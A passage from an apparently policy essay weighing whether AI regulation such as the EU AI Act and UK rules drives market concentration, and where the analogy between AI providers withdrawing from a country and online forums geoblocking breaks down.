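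Kaplan's disclosure seems to weaken this explanation, since it suggests that some leading models cost less than $140 million to train. But besides the final training run, laboratories need chips for thousands of experiments and for serving customers, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An outsider who copied the final run would still lack the research that lowered its cost.

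A different group of firms owns most of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A new laboratory therefore needs investors and a deal with one of a few suppliers, and repealing the AI Act would not provide either.

Regulation matters more among companies that build on existing models. They can download an open model for free or pay to use another firm's, so they do not need billions of dollars for chips. For the Toronto start-up, a €330,000 quality management system could be the largest cost of entering Europe. So AI laws are more likely to increase concentration among small firms that sell applications than among the laboratories that dominate the debate.

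### Where the comparison with forums fails

Most of the forums in the British lists earned little or nothing from their members, while many AI services charge each user. Revenue raises *v*, so an AI provider needs fewer users than a forum to justify complying. But each chatbot answer costs money to compute, which reduces what a user is worth. The provider of a free chatbot may lose money on each British user, which would give it a reason to leave even if compliance cost almost nothing.

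Withdrawal also protects a country less from AI models than from forums. Ofcom can treat a working geoblock as a success because a forum mainly harms people who can visit it, whereas an AI model can also harm people who never use it. If a laboratory blocked the UK, a criminal in another country could still use its model to find and exploit a weakness in a British bank's systems, and the bank would lose a tool that might have helped it find that weakness first.

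The criminal also would not depend on that laboratory for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months. Once an open-weight model is available, people can copy its weights to places that no geoblock or licence controls.

Finally, a forum owner usually writes the rules, runs the site and is responsible for all of it, whereas AI laws divide responsibility between the developer that trains a model, the host that distributes it and the deployer that uses it. One firm's exit can therefore shift its duties to another. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there also becomes responsible for the model. A start-up in Lyon that ignored such an exclusion could breach the licence and inherit duties it cannot meet, because only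 the original developer knows how it trained the model.
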